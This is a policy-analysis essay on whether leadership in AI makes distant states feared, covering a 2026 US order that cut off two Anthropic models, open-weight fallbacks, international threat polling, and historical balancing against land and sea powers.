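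Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, calls European fears "overblown". He sees the order as a hasty reaction to the alleged jailbreak, using the only tool available. He argues that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so without forcing its most profitable companies to stop selling. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also says the order was probably not aimed at Europe, because the models were just as unavailable in the United States.

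The two sides mostly address different questions. Woodward and Rogoyski are right that the United States can withdraw a model from the whole world in an evening, but Reiners is writing about what it wants to do, and the evidence from June supports him. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the use of networks as weapons by the bargaining advantage it brings. In June, only Anthropic had to accept conditions. Washington did not ask other governments for anything, so they could not have made concessions to get the models back.

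The dispute over Greenland also fits Reiners's argument. When President Trump demanded the island in January 2026, he openly tried to coerce eight NATO allies with tariff threats before backing down, but he did not threaten their cloud services.

However, coercing a single country would be easier than the June episode suggests. Anthropic had to shut everyone out because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, whom the company could not quickly identify. Online companies already block whole countries by internet address and billing details, so an order to stop serving customers in Denmark, for example, would be much simpler to carry out, though some Danes would get around it. The exemptions of 26 June also showed that Washington can restore access selectively, which is more useful in bargaining than a cut-off that hits everyone.

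Reiners himself reports that the EU has received no guarantee against another cut-off. Roberto Viola, its most senior digital policy official, went to Washington in the summer to sign a declaration on AI supply chains. His main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he did not get it. Reiners adds that the US has tightened its controls on frontier models since the G7 summit. European governments therefore have good reason to prepare for another cut-off, even if the first was not meant for them.

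### What could replace American AI?

An open-weight model is the cheapest protection against a cutoff, because a government can store its own copy. Kimi K3, the Chinese model discussed earlier, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model takes more equipment, and its developer, Moonshot, recommends at least 64 AI chips working together. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion, which implies roughly $2–3 million for 64. That many chips could serve only a limited number of people. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough domestic computing capacity for a country's sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

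Such a fallback is good enough for many jobs. Woodward and Rogoyski think that sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first often do not require a frontier model. The fallback is less adequate against the most skilled attackers, because Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models in July's cyber tests.

Open-weight models also carry political risks. China could stop its companies from publishing future models, and in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese ones. An association writing on behalf of 179 founders and member companies objected. So did a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, which argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Neither government can easily take back a file already on a ministry's drive. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the models themselves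 rather than rely on downloading them in an emergency.

Almost no country can train a frontier model domestically. The cost of keeping up rises every year, and a single training run may cost over $1 billion by 2027. Britain has strong researchers and a new national supercomputer, Isambard-AI, but it draws only about 5 megawatts, while one cluster for training frontier models uses 25 to 35 times as much.

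Countries can share the expense. The EU wants to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Five would have up to 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single SpaceX site in the United States. The EU's chips would be plenty for running open-weight models across Europe's public services, but probably not enough to keep pace with several expanding American companies.

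These projects still depend heavily on American suppliers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70% of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners were American. In June the European Commission proposed a law that would require government agencies to put sensitive work on services with less foreign control. Chavez objects that even a European-owned cloud may depend on American chips, software and updates, so changing the owner removes only part of Washington's power.

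The United States already uses chips as a chokepoint against China. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it tightened controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China in October 2022, and later extended them to other countries that might pass the goods on. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration sorted all countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under arms embargoes got almost nothing, and the rest faced caps on the computing power they could import. Australia and Japan were in the favoured group, but Mexico, which borders the United States, was not. The Trump administration withdrew the scheme in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

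The controls on China are meant mainly to slow a rival. If they work, they also affect countries that use Chinese models as a backup in case the United States cuts off access. A government that keeps Kimi as its backup would wait longer for each new version, and Kimi might fall further behind the best American models.

### What coercion costs the supplier

A supplier that cuts off its customers loses revenue and gives them a reason to leave. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers, even inferior ones, and that American firms need the income to develop their next products. According to Reiners, the Trump administration relaxed its limits on Nvidia chips in 2025 partly because it feared that Chinese buyers would turn to Huawei for good.

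Satellite navigation is a precedent. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States, while China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. In 2007 the United States promised to build future satellites without the ability to degrade the civilian signal, but by then Europe was already committed to Galileo.

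Some European agencies are already changing suppliers. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that France's domestic intelligence service announced in June it was replacing the American data company Palantir with the French firm ChapsVision. A service that handles such sensitive data must have started planning the change long before the cut-off, so the switch is evidence of older worries about dependence.

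Some customers can also retaliate. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips, which gives Europe a chokepoint of its own. If the United States cut off Europe's cloud services, it would risk losing European cooperation on chips and one of the largest markets for American companies.

Large customers are better protected from coercion than small ones because cutting them off would cost providers more revenue. Losing all of Europe would be a disaster for Amazon and Microsoft, but losing a court, a minor bank or a country of two million people would barely affect their sales. Threats against small targets are therefore more credible, as long as other customers do not conclude they might be next.

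Chavez and Reiners both want Washington to limit its own power by promising trusted partners continued access. The closest existing example is the US agreement with the United Arab Emirates, which American officials have called "ironclad". The promise covers chips and depends on the UAE meeting American security terms. But no law requires the United States to keep it, so a later president could break it.

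### Losing a service and losing territory

Cutting off digital services can kill people. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one hospital trust later found that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death. Far more people could die if a whole country lost its hospital records for months.

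Even so, a cut-off is much less serious than an invasion. Russia has killed many thousands of Ukrainian civilians since 2022 and holds about a fifth of the country. The deaths are permanent, and Ukraine can get the land back only from Russia. A government can reverse a cut-off with a letter, as Washington did in June, and the harm shrinks as the target country finds substitutes. The supplier also gains no control over that country's police, courts or elections.

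In the earlier example of a neighbour and a distant AI leader, digital harm counted as half as serious as conventional harm. That weight is far too high for a cut-off like the one in June. It might be reasonable for a sudden and lasting loss of most cloud services, but no country has experienced one.

A cut-off is most dangerous to a country that already faces a hostile neighbour. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, which made it harder for Ukraine to see Russian attacks coming and to aim its own long-range weapons. Private suppliers have similar power. Chavez notes that SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service without any order from Washington. Ukraine had reason to fear such interruptions mainly because the Russian army was already on its territory. A country at peace would have found them expensive and irritating.

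## Which countries do people and governments name as threats?

The two AI leaders cause the most alarm in their own regions. If people feared states according to their digital reach, both would frighten people about equally everywhere. Fear of the United States has also grown quickly among its European allies since 2025, but the evidence links that growth more closely to tariffs, territorial demands and war than to AI.

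### Pew's open question

For *People in Many Countries Consider the U.S. an Important Ally*, Pew Research Center interviewed 31,938 adults in 25 countries between January and April 2025 and asked which country posed the greatest threat to their own. Respondents had no list to choose from, so the question did not suggest an answer.

Many people in Pew's survey named a country in their own region as a threat. In Greece, 74% named Turkey and only 3% Russia, although Turkey is a NATO ally and Russia has nuclear weapons and some of the world's most active hackers. In India, 41% named Pakistan and about a third China. More South Koreans named North Korea (40%) than China (about a third), and 52% of Israelis named Iran. Russia was the most common answer in eight of the ten European countries surveyed. Pew concluded that proximity and past conflict both seem to matter.

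Australia is an exception. About half of Australians and half of Japanese people named China, although Beijing is about 9,000 km from Canberra and only 2,100 km from Tokyo. Australia has no powerful enemy nearby, so a distant one can rank first by default. China had also shown that its navy could reach the region by holding live-fire exercises in the sea between Australia and New Zealand in February 2025.

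The United States was the most common answer in six countries and tied for first place in two more. The table shows how often people named it in five countries and how far each capital is from Washington.

| Country | Distance from Washington | Named the US in 2019 | Named the US in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 3,000 km | 56% | 68% |
| Canada | 700 km | 20% | 59% |
| Turkey | 8,700 km | 46% | 30% |
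| Argentina | 8,400 km | 40% | 24% |
| Israel | 9,500 km | 4% | 1% |

All five countries face the same AI leader, the United States. Its neighbours, Canada and Mexico, were the most likely to name it as a threat in 2025, as Walt would expect. But Turkey, Argentina and Israel are at similar distances from Washington, and the share of people naming it as a threat ranged from 1% to 30% among them. Relations with Washington explain that difference better than distance or computing power does, since Israel depends on American weapons and diplomatic support.

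The changes since 2019 are also hard to attribute to AI. American companies released ChatGPT and its successors in those years, yet fear of the United States fell in Turkey, Argentina and Israel and almost tripled in Canada. Canada had the same long border in 2019, when only 20% named the United States as a threat. Proximity had not been enough to alarm most Canadians while they thought the United States was friendly. By early 2025, President Trump was imposing tariffs on Canadian goods and talking about making Canada the 51st state.

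Distance can't explain disagreements within a country either. In the United States, 58% of Republicans named China, compared with 28% of Democrats, who more often named Russia. In Hungary, supporters of the Fidesz party were about three times as likely as other Hungarians to name neighbouring Ukraine.

Pew asked only for the greatest threat, so a Greek who feared Turkey most and the United States almost as much would count only towards Turkey. A low share for the United States may therefore mean that people feel safe from it or that they fear a neighbour more. Polls that ask about each country separately avoid this ambiguity.

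### Fear of Russia at different distances

Russia is a good test of proximity because European countries lie at different distances from it, but its hackers can reach all of them. Daily Sabah's *Poll finds most EU citizens see 'high risk' of war with Russia* (2025) reports a survey of nine EU countries by the polling firm Cluster17 in late November 2025. In Poland, which borders Russia, 77% of respondents saw a high or very high risk of war between Russia and their country in the coming years. The share was 51% in Germany and 54% in France. In Italy, 65% thought the risk was low or nonexistent, so at most 35% thought it was high.

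Poland fits the expected pattern, but France and Italy don't. Paris and Rome are both about 2,400 to 2,500 km from Moscow, yet the French were far more worried than the Italians, and slightly more worried than the Germans, who live closer to Russia. In the same poll, 81% of respondents saw little or no chance of war with China. China's position as an AI leader evidently did not make Europeans expect to fight it, though the question didn't cover spying or economic pressure.

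More exceptions appear in the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. According to Re: Russia's *A Quasi-existential Threat*, 76% of EU citizens in spring 2026 considered the invasion of Ukraine a threat to European security. Agreement was strongest in Denmark, the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Portugal, and weakest in Bulgaria, Greece, Cyprus and Hungary. Portugal was thus among the most concerned countries and Bulgaria among the least, although Lisbon is more than twice as far from Moscow as Sofia is. The question was about Europe's security rather than that of each respondent's own country, which may have reduced the effect of distance.

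Even so, threat perception across Europe generally varies with distance from Russia. In *Too Close to Ignore*, De Vries used Eurobarometer data to show that people in EU countries closer to Russia were more likely to see the invasion as a direct threat and more willing to support Ukraine and European defence cooperation. She treats distance from Moscow as a stand-in for both present vulnerability and memories of the past, so her result doesn't show how much each contributes.

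Malet and Hegewald (2025) went further towards separating them in *The changing geography of support for European integration*. They combined eight Eurobarometer surveys from July 2020 to June 2023, with 211,612 respondents in 229 regions, and measured the distance from each region's centre to the Russian border. They used the logarithm of that distance, so the difference between 100 and 200 km counts as much as the difference between 1,000 and 2,000 km. Then they compared each region with itself before and after the invasion and removed the changes common to all regions.

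After the invasion, support for a common EU defence policy rose by about 12 percentage points more in the closest region than in the most distant one. The difference was also 12 points for a common foreign policy and nearly 20 for admitting new members to the EU. When Malet and Hegewald instead divided the regions into three groups by distance, support for common defence rose by 5 points more in the nearest group than in the farthest. Average support across Europe hardly changed because it rose in some regions and fell in others.

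These figures measure support for common defence, not fear. A person could want a European army for many reasons, and a frightened person could prefer to rely on NATO. But Malet and Hegewald also found a moderate correlation between a region's closeness to Russia and how often its residents agreed that the invasion threatened their country. Closeness had no significant effect on support for EU policies on trade, labour rules or the digital market, so people near Russia had not simply become more supportive of the EU in general.

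Because the study compares each region with its own past, a fixed difference, such as having once belonged to the Soviet Union, can't produce the result by itself. That history could still make people react more strongly to the same news. Linus Terhorst, a researcher quoted in RUSI's *The closer to Russia the greater the fear, opinion poll finds* (2025), noted that Poland and Lithuania both border Russia and once belonged to Moscow's empire. He also saw a similar division in the Cold War, when support for defence spending rose towards the east and Spain was fairly unconcerned.

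The invasion changed what people everywhere believed about Russia's intentions, but it changed their policy preferences most where Russian troops were closest. Proximity seems to have made what people learned about those intentions more alarming. This is more specific than saying that people fear their neighbours, and it also fits Canada.

Governments show a similar pattern. Haas et al. compared how seriously European states took the Russian threat and how high they ranked it among their security concerns. After 2022, concern rose almost everywhere and national differences narrowed, but large ones remained. Haas et al. attribute the remaining differences to geographic exposure combined with each country's strategic culture, meaning its established habits of thinking about security.

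### Europeans and the United States

In March 2026 Cluster17 surveyed 6,698 people in six EU countries for the news organisation Politico. Respondents classified each of several powers as a close ally, partner, competitor or threat to Europe. Cluster17's *Pan-European Pulse* (2026) gives the results by country, along with answers about American technology companies and the war with Iran, which was then about two weeks old.

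| Country | Russia is a threat | US is a threat | China is a threat | Distrust US tech firms with personal data | Strongly disapprove of Iran war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 74% | 51% | 25% | 86% | 56% |
| Italy | 51% | 46% | 20% | 85% | 62% |
| Belgium | 77% | 42% | 38% | 87% | 48% |
| France | 69% | 37% | 43% | 87% | 32% |
| Germany | 72% | 30% | 23% | 91% | 36% |
| Poland | 92% | 13% | 37% | 62% | 25% |
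| All six | 70% | 36% | 29% | 84% | 42% |

More Europeans saw a threat in the United States, an ally across an ocean, than in China. bne IntelliNews' *Europeans fear Washington more than Beijing for the first time, Politico reports* (2026) says that 21% of the French called the United States a threat in 2021, compared with 37% in this poll. That is hard to reconcile with a simple argument that people feel less threatened by distant countries. But Russia still came first in every country, usually by a wide margin, despite being far behind the United States and China in AI.

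Other polls also found that people increasingly mistrusted Washington but feared Moscow more. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2026* (2026) found that people in every country surveyed considered the United States more threatening than a year earlier. Except in China and India, they still rated Russia as considerably more threatening than the United States.

The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, surveyed 19,481 people in 15 European countries in May 2026. *Home Alone* (Kobzová and Zerka, 2026) reports that only 11% considered the United States an ally, down from 16% six months earlier and 22% in November 2024. A quarter called it a rival or an adversary. Half chose "necessary partner", which fits hedging better than fear. *Europe's Call for Greater Independence* (Bertelsmann Stiftung, 2026) likewise found that 58% of EU citizens mistrusted the United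 States, but 31% still named it as the EU's most important ally, more than named any other country.

Some of the European fear of the United States may be fear of Russia. Majorities in every country in the ECFR poll thought the United States would not help them if they were attacked. People who expect to face Russia alone have good reason to see Washington's behaviour as dangerous, even if they don't think it would attack Europe. In that case, the danger still comes from the nearby state. Re: Russia argues that losing confidence in American protection made Europeans more sensitive to the Russian threat.

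### Polls since June 2026

The American order that cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026 gave people an example of what a country that leads in AI can do at a distance. From 17 June to 1 July, while the models were unavailable, the polling firm YouGov asked 14,725 adults in seven countries which country was the biggest threat to world peace. According to Voronoi's *Which Countries Are the Biggest Threats to World Peace?* (2026), Russia came first in all four European countries in the poll, with the highest share in Poland, and the United States came first in Canada and Australia. The poll can't show whether the cut-off changed anyone's mind, because no matching poll was taken just before it.

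The Rockefeller Foundation's *Seeking Security and Opportunity in a Stormy World* (2026) reports on a larger survey that followed in July and August and covered 35,399 adults in 34 countries. Neither the United States nor China had majority support as a world leader, and 61% would back a coalition that tackled global problems without either of them.

According to *民调：45%的美国人认为中国是主要威胁* (2026), published by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, 34% of the survey's respondents outside the United States named the United States as a major threat, and 30% of those outside China named China. Russia's government benefits from reports that people fear the United States, and Sputnik gave no worldwide figure for Russia. But its account broadly agrees with a Reuters report carried by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk in *全球34國民調：民眾支持國際合作 對美中領導不放心* (2026), which says that many respondents saw both the United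 States and China as threats.

Fear of each AI leader was strongest in its own part of the world, even weeks after an episode that showed how far such a state can reach. Sputnik reported that people in Latin America were the most likely to name the United States as a threat. The shares naming China were highest in the Philippines (70%), Japan (67%), South Korea (62%) and India (48%).

Distance itself may not cause this pattern. China has territorial disputes with the Philippines, Japan and India, and the United States has a long history of intervention in Latin America. Both also keep far more military power in their own regions than most distant states could. But the polls show little sign that these regional differences are shrinking, as they should be if AI had made distance irrelevant to fear. Between 2019 and 2025, the share of Pew's respondents naming China rose by 16 points in neighbouring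 India and fell by 15 points in Canada.

Some widely quoted results seem to show the opposite because respondents were asked about threats to the world, not to their own country. *Major study shows world sees USA as biggest threat, and prefers China*, an article on Geopolitical Economy Report, a website hostile to American foreign policy, cites the 2026 Democracy Perception Index. People in 65 of 84 countries most often named the United States as the biggest threat to the world. A state's danger to the whole world probably depends more on its total power than on its distance from the respondent, and Walt's theory is about danger to one's own state. A Kenyan may well consider the United States the biggest threat to the world while worrying more about Somalia, which tied with the United States in Pew's question about threats to Kenya itself. The index's national rankings are also imprecise,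 because they rest on an average of only about 285 interviews per country.

### Intelligence assessments

Intelligence services' published assessments show what a government is willing to call a threat. In December 2025, the Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Intelligence Outlook 2025* (2025) gave an unusual warning about an ally. It said the United States was using its economic and technological strength as an instrument of power, "also against allies and partners". It mentioned threats of high tariffs and added that the use of American military force, even against allies, was no longer ruled out.

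Danish intelligence has described the United States as a security challenge, whereas earlier editions of its assessment concentrated on Russia and China. Jon Rahbek-Clemmensen of the Royal Danish Defence College called the change "almost a seismic shift", according to ArcticToday's *Danish intelligence recasts U.S. as security challenge in seismic shift*.

Denmark's main dispute with Washington is over Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom that lies next to North America and has an American military base. Because Greenland is close to the United States, Denmark's concern about Washington is a poor example of fear of a distant state. The Danish assessment refers to technological strength in general and does not describe AI as a weapon that Washington might use against Denmark. Its chapter on global power describes AI as a field of competition between the United States and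 China, with probable military uses.

The assessment is also much more specific about Russia. It describes a hybrid war against NATO that includes sabotage and destructive cyberattacks. Danish intelligence officers expected the military threat from Russia to grow, although they saw no threat of a regular military attack on Denmark at the time. They also expected doubts about American protection to make Russia more willing to intensify its hybrid attacks, so they worried about American policy partly because of what Russia, a nearer state, might do.

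Other European assessments also put Russia first. The Centre for European Reform's *Rearming Europe for deterrence* (2026) reports that several European intelligence agencies think Russia may try to attack a NATO state by 2030. EUISS (2026), the EU's security research institute, calls Russia the "pacing threat", the one against which Europe should measure its defences. It cites Russia's proximity, the size and capabilities of its forces, and its demonstrated willingness to use force, which are nearly the same factors Walt listed four decades earlier.

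The best example of a government worrying about AI in a distant state is the United States. Its intelligence agencies judged in their public threat assessment of March 2025 that China aimed to replace it as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. But the United States is the other AI leader and China's chief military rival in the Pacific, so its concern about losing its lead is weak evidence of how a country with no frontier models sees either of them.

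### Separating the possible causes

Europeans, Canadians and others have had several reasons to fear the United States since 2025, including digital dependence. We can roughly separate these causes by comparing when and where fear rose with when and where each cause was strongest.

Digital dependence does not fit the timing of changes in British opinion well. Britain's National Centre for Social Research has repeatedly asked people whether the United States is a serious threat to world peace. EconoTimes' *UK Survey Finds 74% View U.S. as Serious Threat to World Peace* (2026) reports that 36% said so in 2024, 71% in spring 2025, 54% that autumn and 74% in spring 2026. The distance between the two countries stayed the same, and Britain did not give up a large part of its American cloud services in the summer of 2025. A fall of 17 points within months must have a cause that changes quickly,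 and the obvious candidate is American foreign policy. All four readings also predate the cut-off of June 2026.

Fear of the United States is also highest in countries that have had particular disputes with it. *Re: Russia* reports that 13% of people across ECFR's 15 countries regarded the United States as an adversary, compared with between 20% and 25% in Denmark, Spain and Switzerland. Trump had demanded Greenland from Denmark, criticised Spain for its reluctance to take part in the war with Iran, and imposed 39% tariffs on Switzerland in 2025. There is no reason to think these three countries depend on American software much more than the other twelve do.

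In the six countries Politico polled, people were more likely to call the United States a threat where strong disapproval of the war was more common. The correlation is 0.87 (1 would be perfect), and 0.84 without Poland. The correlation with distrust of American technology companies is 0.74, but that depends entirely on Poland, where people were unusually friendly to both the companies and the United States. Without Poland, it is strongly negative. Germans distrusted the companies most, but were less likely to call the United States a threat than people in any other country polled except Poland.

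Six countries are far too few to draw a firm conclusion from, and people may have opposed the war because they already disliked the United States. Distrust of how a company handles personal data is also different from fear that Washington will switch off a service. Still, if worries about American technology drove fear of the United States, Germany should have been near the top of the list.

People can want to depend less on a supplier without seeing it as a threat. In the same poll, 87% of respondents agreed that Europe should become more self-reliant even at a higher economic cost. Among Poles, 89% agreed, but only 13% called the United States a threat.

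In ECFR's survey, 53% expected relations with the United States to recover after Trump leaves office, while 27% thought the damage was more lasting. The United States will presumably still have its cloud companies and frontier models under the next president, so people who expect relations to recover are mostly worried about the present government's intentions rather than the country's capabilities.

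On this evidence, tariffs, territorial threats and the Iran war play a much larger role than AI, but their individual effects can't be separated precisely because they come from the same president and often overlap in time. Digital dependence may also make a threat from Washington more alarming to a country whose hospitals run on American servers, just as the invasion of Ukraine had more effect on people close to Russia. Polls that measure only which countries people find threatening would not detect this.

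### An experiment that would isolate AI

None of these polls isolates the effect of AI on fear. To do that, researchers would need to describe an imaginary country and randomly change one detail at a time. Experiments on cyberattacks already use this method. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described attacks on the United States that did similar damage by different means. Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack. This suggests that people judge digital harm less severely even when the damage is similar. However, the experiment measured support for retaliation rather than fear, and it did not test the effect of the attacker's distance.

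A suitable experiment would describe a foreign country that either borders the respondent's own or lies 8,000 km away. In half of the descriptions, that country would lead the world in AI and supply many of the models and cloud services used by the respondent's government. Every description would give the country the same army, wealth, political system and relations with the respondent's country, because people might otherwise assume that a neighbour is hostile or that a technology leader is American. Respondents would rate the threat from that country from 0 to 10.

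Two invented sets of results show how to read the answers.

| Average threat rating | Neighbour | Distant state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country leads in AI | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| With an AI lead, if AI cancels distance | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| With an AI lead, if AI adds fear everywhere | 8 | 5 | 3 |

If AI cancels the effect of distance, the gap in threat ratings between the neighbour and the distant state should shrink, but if AI only makes a country look stronger, both ratings should rise and the gap should stay the same. Researchers would need to test both states to distinguish these explanations.

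Detecting a change in the gap takes a larger sample than detecting a change in one rating. If individual ratings typically vary by about 2.5 points around the average, researchers would need roughly 800 people in each country for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in the gap, and about 3,100 for a half-point change. An ordinary polling firm could survey either number of people.

Researchers could also vary the country's behaviour. In one version it would make no demands, and in another it would threaten to cut off AI services unless the respondent's government changed a policy. That would show whether people fear dependence itself or only a supplier that exploits it.

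An experiment with imaginary countries leaves out the memories and loyalties that shape real opinions, so researchers should pair it with a survey that interviews the same people repeatedly. If a government cut off AI services again, they could compare how fear changed in near and distant countries that depended on those services heavily or lightly. They would need to have asked the same questions shortly beforehand, which nobody seems to have done in June 2026.

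## Do states form alliances against a powerful state far away?

Over the past five centuries, Europe's great powers often allied against the strongest army on their continent but much less often against the strongest navy in the world. The United States now has the strongest navy and leads in AI. If an AI leader resembles a sea power, other states may resent it, imitate it and buy from it without allying against it.

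### Five centuries of great-power alliances

After the Cold War, no coalition of great powers formed against the United States, despite its unprecedented power. This puzzled many scholars, who assumed that great powers almost always balance against the strongest state. Levy and Thompson (2010) argued in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* that this assumption holds for Europe, and perhaps a few other continents, but not for the global system of sea power and trade.

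Levy and Thompson therefore treated Europe and the world's oceans as separate systems, each with its own leader. In Europe the leader was the state with the most powerful army, such as France under Louis XIV and Napoleon. At sea it was the Netherlands in the 17th century, then Britain, and later the United States. For each system, they compared how concentrated power was with how often other great powers allied against the leader and how many joined.

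In Europe, states often formed coalitions against the leading power. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, argued that great powers systematically opposed a leading land power when it came close to dominating the continent, but not when it was weaker. In a 2005 article, they had put the threshold at about a third of the great powers' combined military capabilities.

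Coalitions against the leading sea power were much rarer. The larger the leader's share of naval power, the fewer and smaller these coalitions became, and great powers allied with the leader more often than against it. If strength alone caused states to balance against a power, the opposite should have happened.

Only a few states have been the leading naval power in five hundred years, so one unusual case can sway the result. The study also covers only alliances among great powers, which leaves out countries like Denmark and Canada. In 2007, Levy and Thompson themselves thought the arrangements behind the pattern were specific to those centuries and probably would not apply to other systems.

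### Why navies caused less alarm than armies

A large army can cross a border, seize land, overthrow a government and impose a new social system. Levy and Thompson argue that governments fear this more than anything else. Sea powers usually have smaller armies and less reason to invade, because they build navies mainly to protect and expand trade. A state that dominates world markets may charge unfair prices or keep others out, but other states resent this much less than they fear conquest. During the First World War the writer Norman Angell explained in similar terms why the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism", his word for naval dominance.

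A sea power is also a useful ally. It can help against a threatening land power, it offers access to trade, and its partners may share the gains if they win. In the wars against Napoleon, for example, Britain opened a front in Spain and Portugal, which were easier to reach by sea than by land, and wore down the French there, according to Paine's *By Land or by Sea* (2025). Nearly every country in Europe suffered extensive war damage, but Britain's economy came through unharmed, so it could go on paying for coalitions.

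In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argued instead that large bodies of water stop armies, whatever the state on the other side wants. Troops who land on a defended coast arrive in small numbers and without most of their heavy weapons, while the defender brings up reinforcements by road and rail. Mearsheimer counted twelve invasions of France and Russia since 1792. Eleven came over land and one, in the Crimean War, came by sea.

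These explanations differ on how other great powers would react if a sea power built a huge army. Levy and Thompson's implies that they should start to worry, because the sea power would then have the means of conquest. Mearsheimer's implies that they could stay fairly calm as long as the army had to cross an ocean and had no foothold on their side.

### What a count of alliances leaves out

States can balance without allies by building up their own forces, and a list of alliances misses this. Germany began building its battle fleet around 1900, but the fleet would not appear in a list of alliances against Britain. In AI, such a list would also miss China's effort to make its own advanced chips, which is a way of balancing against the United States.

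The absence of a coalition may also mean that states thought none could win. Napoleon assembled an invasion army on the Channel coast between 1803 and 1805 but never got it across. If a state's navy can stop any invasion, other states may not oppose that state even though they fear it. Fiammenghi argues that a state becomes safe again once no coalition could defeat it, which fits Levy and Thompson's results as well as their own explanation does.

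Some coalitions against sea powers did form. In 1672 England and France attacked the Netherlands together, and by the end of 1780 Britain was at war with France, Spain and the Netherlands while it fought to keep its American colonies. Levy and Thompson expect sea powers to threaten each other more than they threaten land powers, which can explain part of this. In 1672 England, itself a sea power, wanted Dutch trade, while France wanted Dutch territory.

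Weaker states had much more to fear from sea powers than the great powers did. In 1765 the English East India Company, which had come to Bengal to trade, took over collecting its taxes, and Britain eventually ruled most of India. Britain also took Hong Kong from China in 1842. Levy and Thompson limit their claim to the territory of other leading powers, so it offers little reassurance to a small country wondering how a dominant AI supplier might treat it.

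### Distance, the kind of power, or intentions?

Distance in kilometres can't explain why Britain faced so few hostile coalitions, because only about 33 km of water separate Dover from the French coast. But invading the continent from Britain was hard, and Britain was unlikely to try. If distance protected the continental powers at all, it did so as a barrier to armies, as Mearsheimer describes.

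Whether a state is a land power or a sea power does not fully explain the pattern either. In the 1980s the United States had roughly a quarter of a million troops in West Germany, which made it a land power in Europe as well as a sea power. West Germany still did not form an alliance against it. The West Germans wanted the troops there because they feared the Soviet Union and believed that the Americans did not want to take German land.

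Both cases are consistent with an explanation based on intentions, which also explains why some distant states did oppose the United States. Walt (2026) writes in the *Foreign Policy* article *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* that Russia, China, North Korea and Iran worked harder than others to counter American power because they had more reason to feel threatened by it. Tehran is about 10,000 km from Washington, but American bases and fleets near these countries made the threat more immediate. Their behaviour shows that an ocean does not prevent states from balancing against a hostile state with forces nearby, but it doesn't show that distance is irrelevant.

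A state's distance and the kind of power it has also affect what others believe about its intentions. Its promise not to annex a country is easier to believe if it could hardly invade and would gain little from ruling there. A neighbour with a large army could change its mind next year and invade. The great powers may have tolerated British dominance at sea for so long because they did not have to trust Britain very much.

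### Does an AI leader resemble a sea power?

The comparison fits the United States in several ways. Its AI and cloud companies make money from foreign customers, as British merchants did, and gain nothing from ruling them. Software can't hold a town or collect taxes without local cooperation. Customers benefit from the services, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier. Levy and Thompson add that leading sea powers set up international rules and institutions to protect their position, and Washington is doing this with its alliance on AI supply chains.

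Sea powers could cut other states off, just as an AI leader can. Britain cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables within a day of declaring war in August 1914, and its wartime blockade contributed to hundreds of thousands of German civilian deaths from hunger and disease. Cutting off cloud services is quicker than a blockade and needs no ships, but it is unlikely to be deadlier.

British interference with trade did provoke a limited coalition. In 1780 Russia, Denmark-Norway and Sweden formed the League of Armed Neutrality because British warships kept stopping and searching their merchant ships. Several other states joined later. The members wanted safe passage for their goods and did not try to defeat Britain or break up its empire. If governments ever join forces against a leading AI state for cutting off access to its technology, they are more likely to agree on something similarly limited,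 such as sharing servers and models with any member that loses access, than to form a military alliance.

A more important difference is access to other states' internal systems. A warship could stop a country's trade but not read its cabinet papers. A state that leads in AI has legal power over companies that store ministries' email and records, and increasingly over models that officials use to draft and analyse documents. It could learn a government's negotiating position before talks begin, or find out which politicians have damaging secrets. That is closer to interference in domestic politics than anything a navy could do offshore, and Levy and Thompson count such interference among the gravest threats.

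Allies have tolerated some spying by a state they considered friendly. In October 2013 German media reported that American intelligence had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. Germany protested and joined Brazil in sponsoring a United Nations resolution on digital privacy, but it stayed in NATO and did not ask American troops to leave. Germans might react differently to spying by an American government that also made claims on European territory.

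Mearsheimer's argument is of little help to an AI leader's customers, because water protects them from the leader's army but does not slow down data. Levy and Thompson's argument applies more easily, since it depends on what the leading state wants and whether it can seize land. Their argument weakens once the AI leader starts to demand territory.

China resembles a sea power much less than the United States does. It has land borders with 14 countries and a very large army, so its neighbours would have reasons to balance against it even if it had no AI industry. In Africa or Latin America, where its army can hardly reach, China appears mainly as a seller, lender and builder. Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world as the G7 debates*, reports that China's top diplomat called in June for a global organisation for AI cooperation. China also has less hold over users of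 its open-weight models than Washington has over users of closed American models, because users can keep their copies of open-weight models. The same AI leader can therefore look like a land power to India and a sea power to Brazil.

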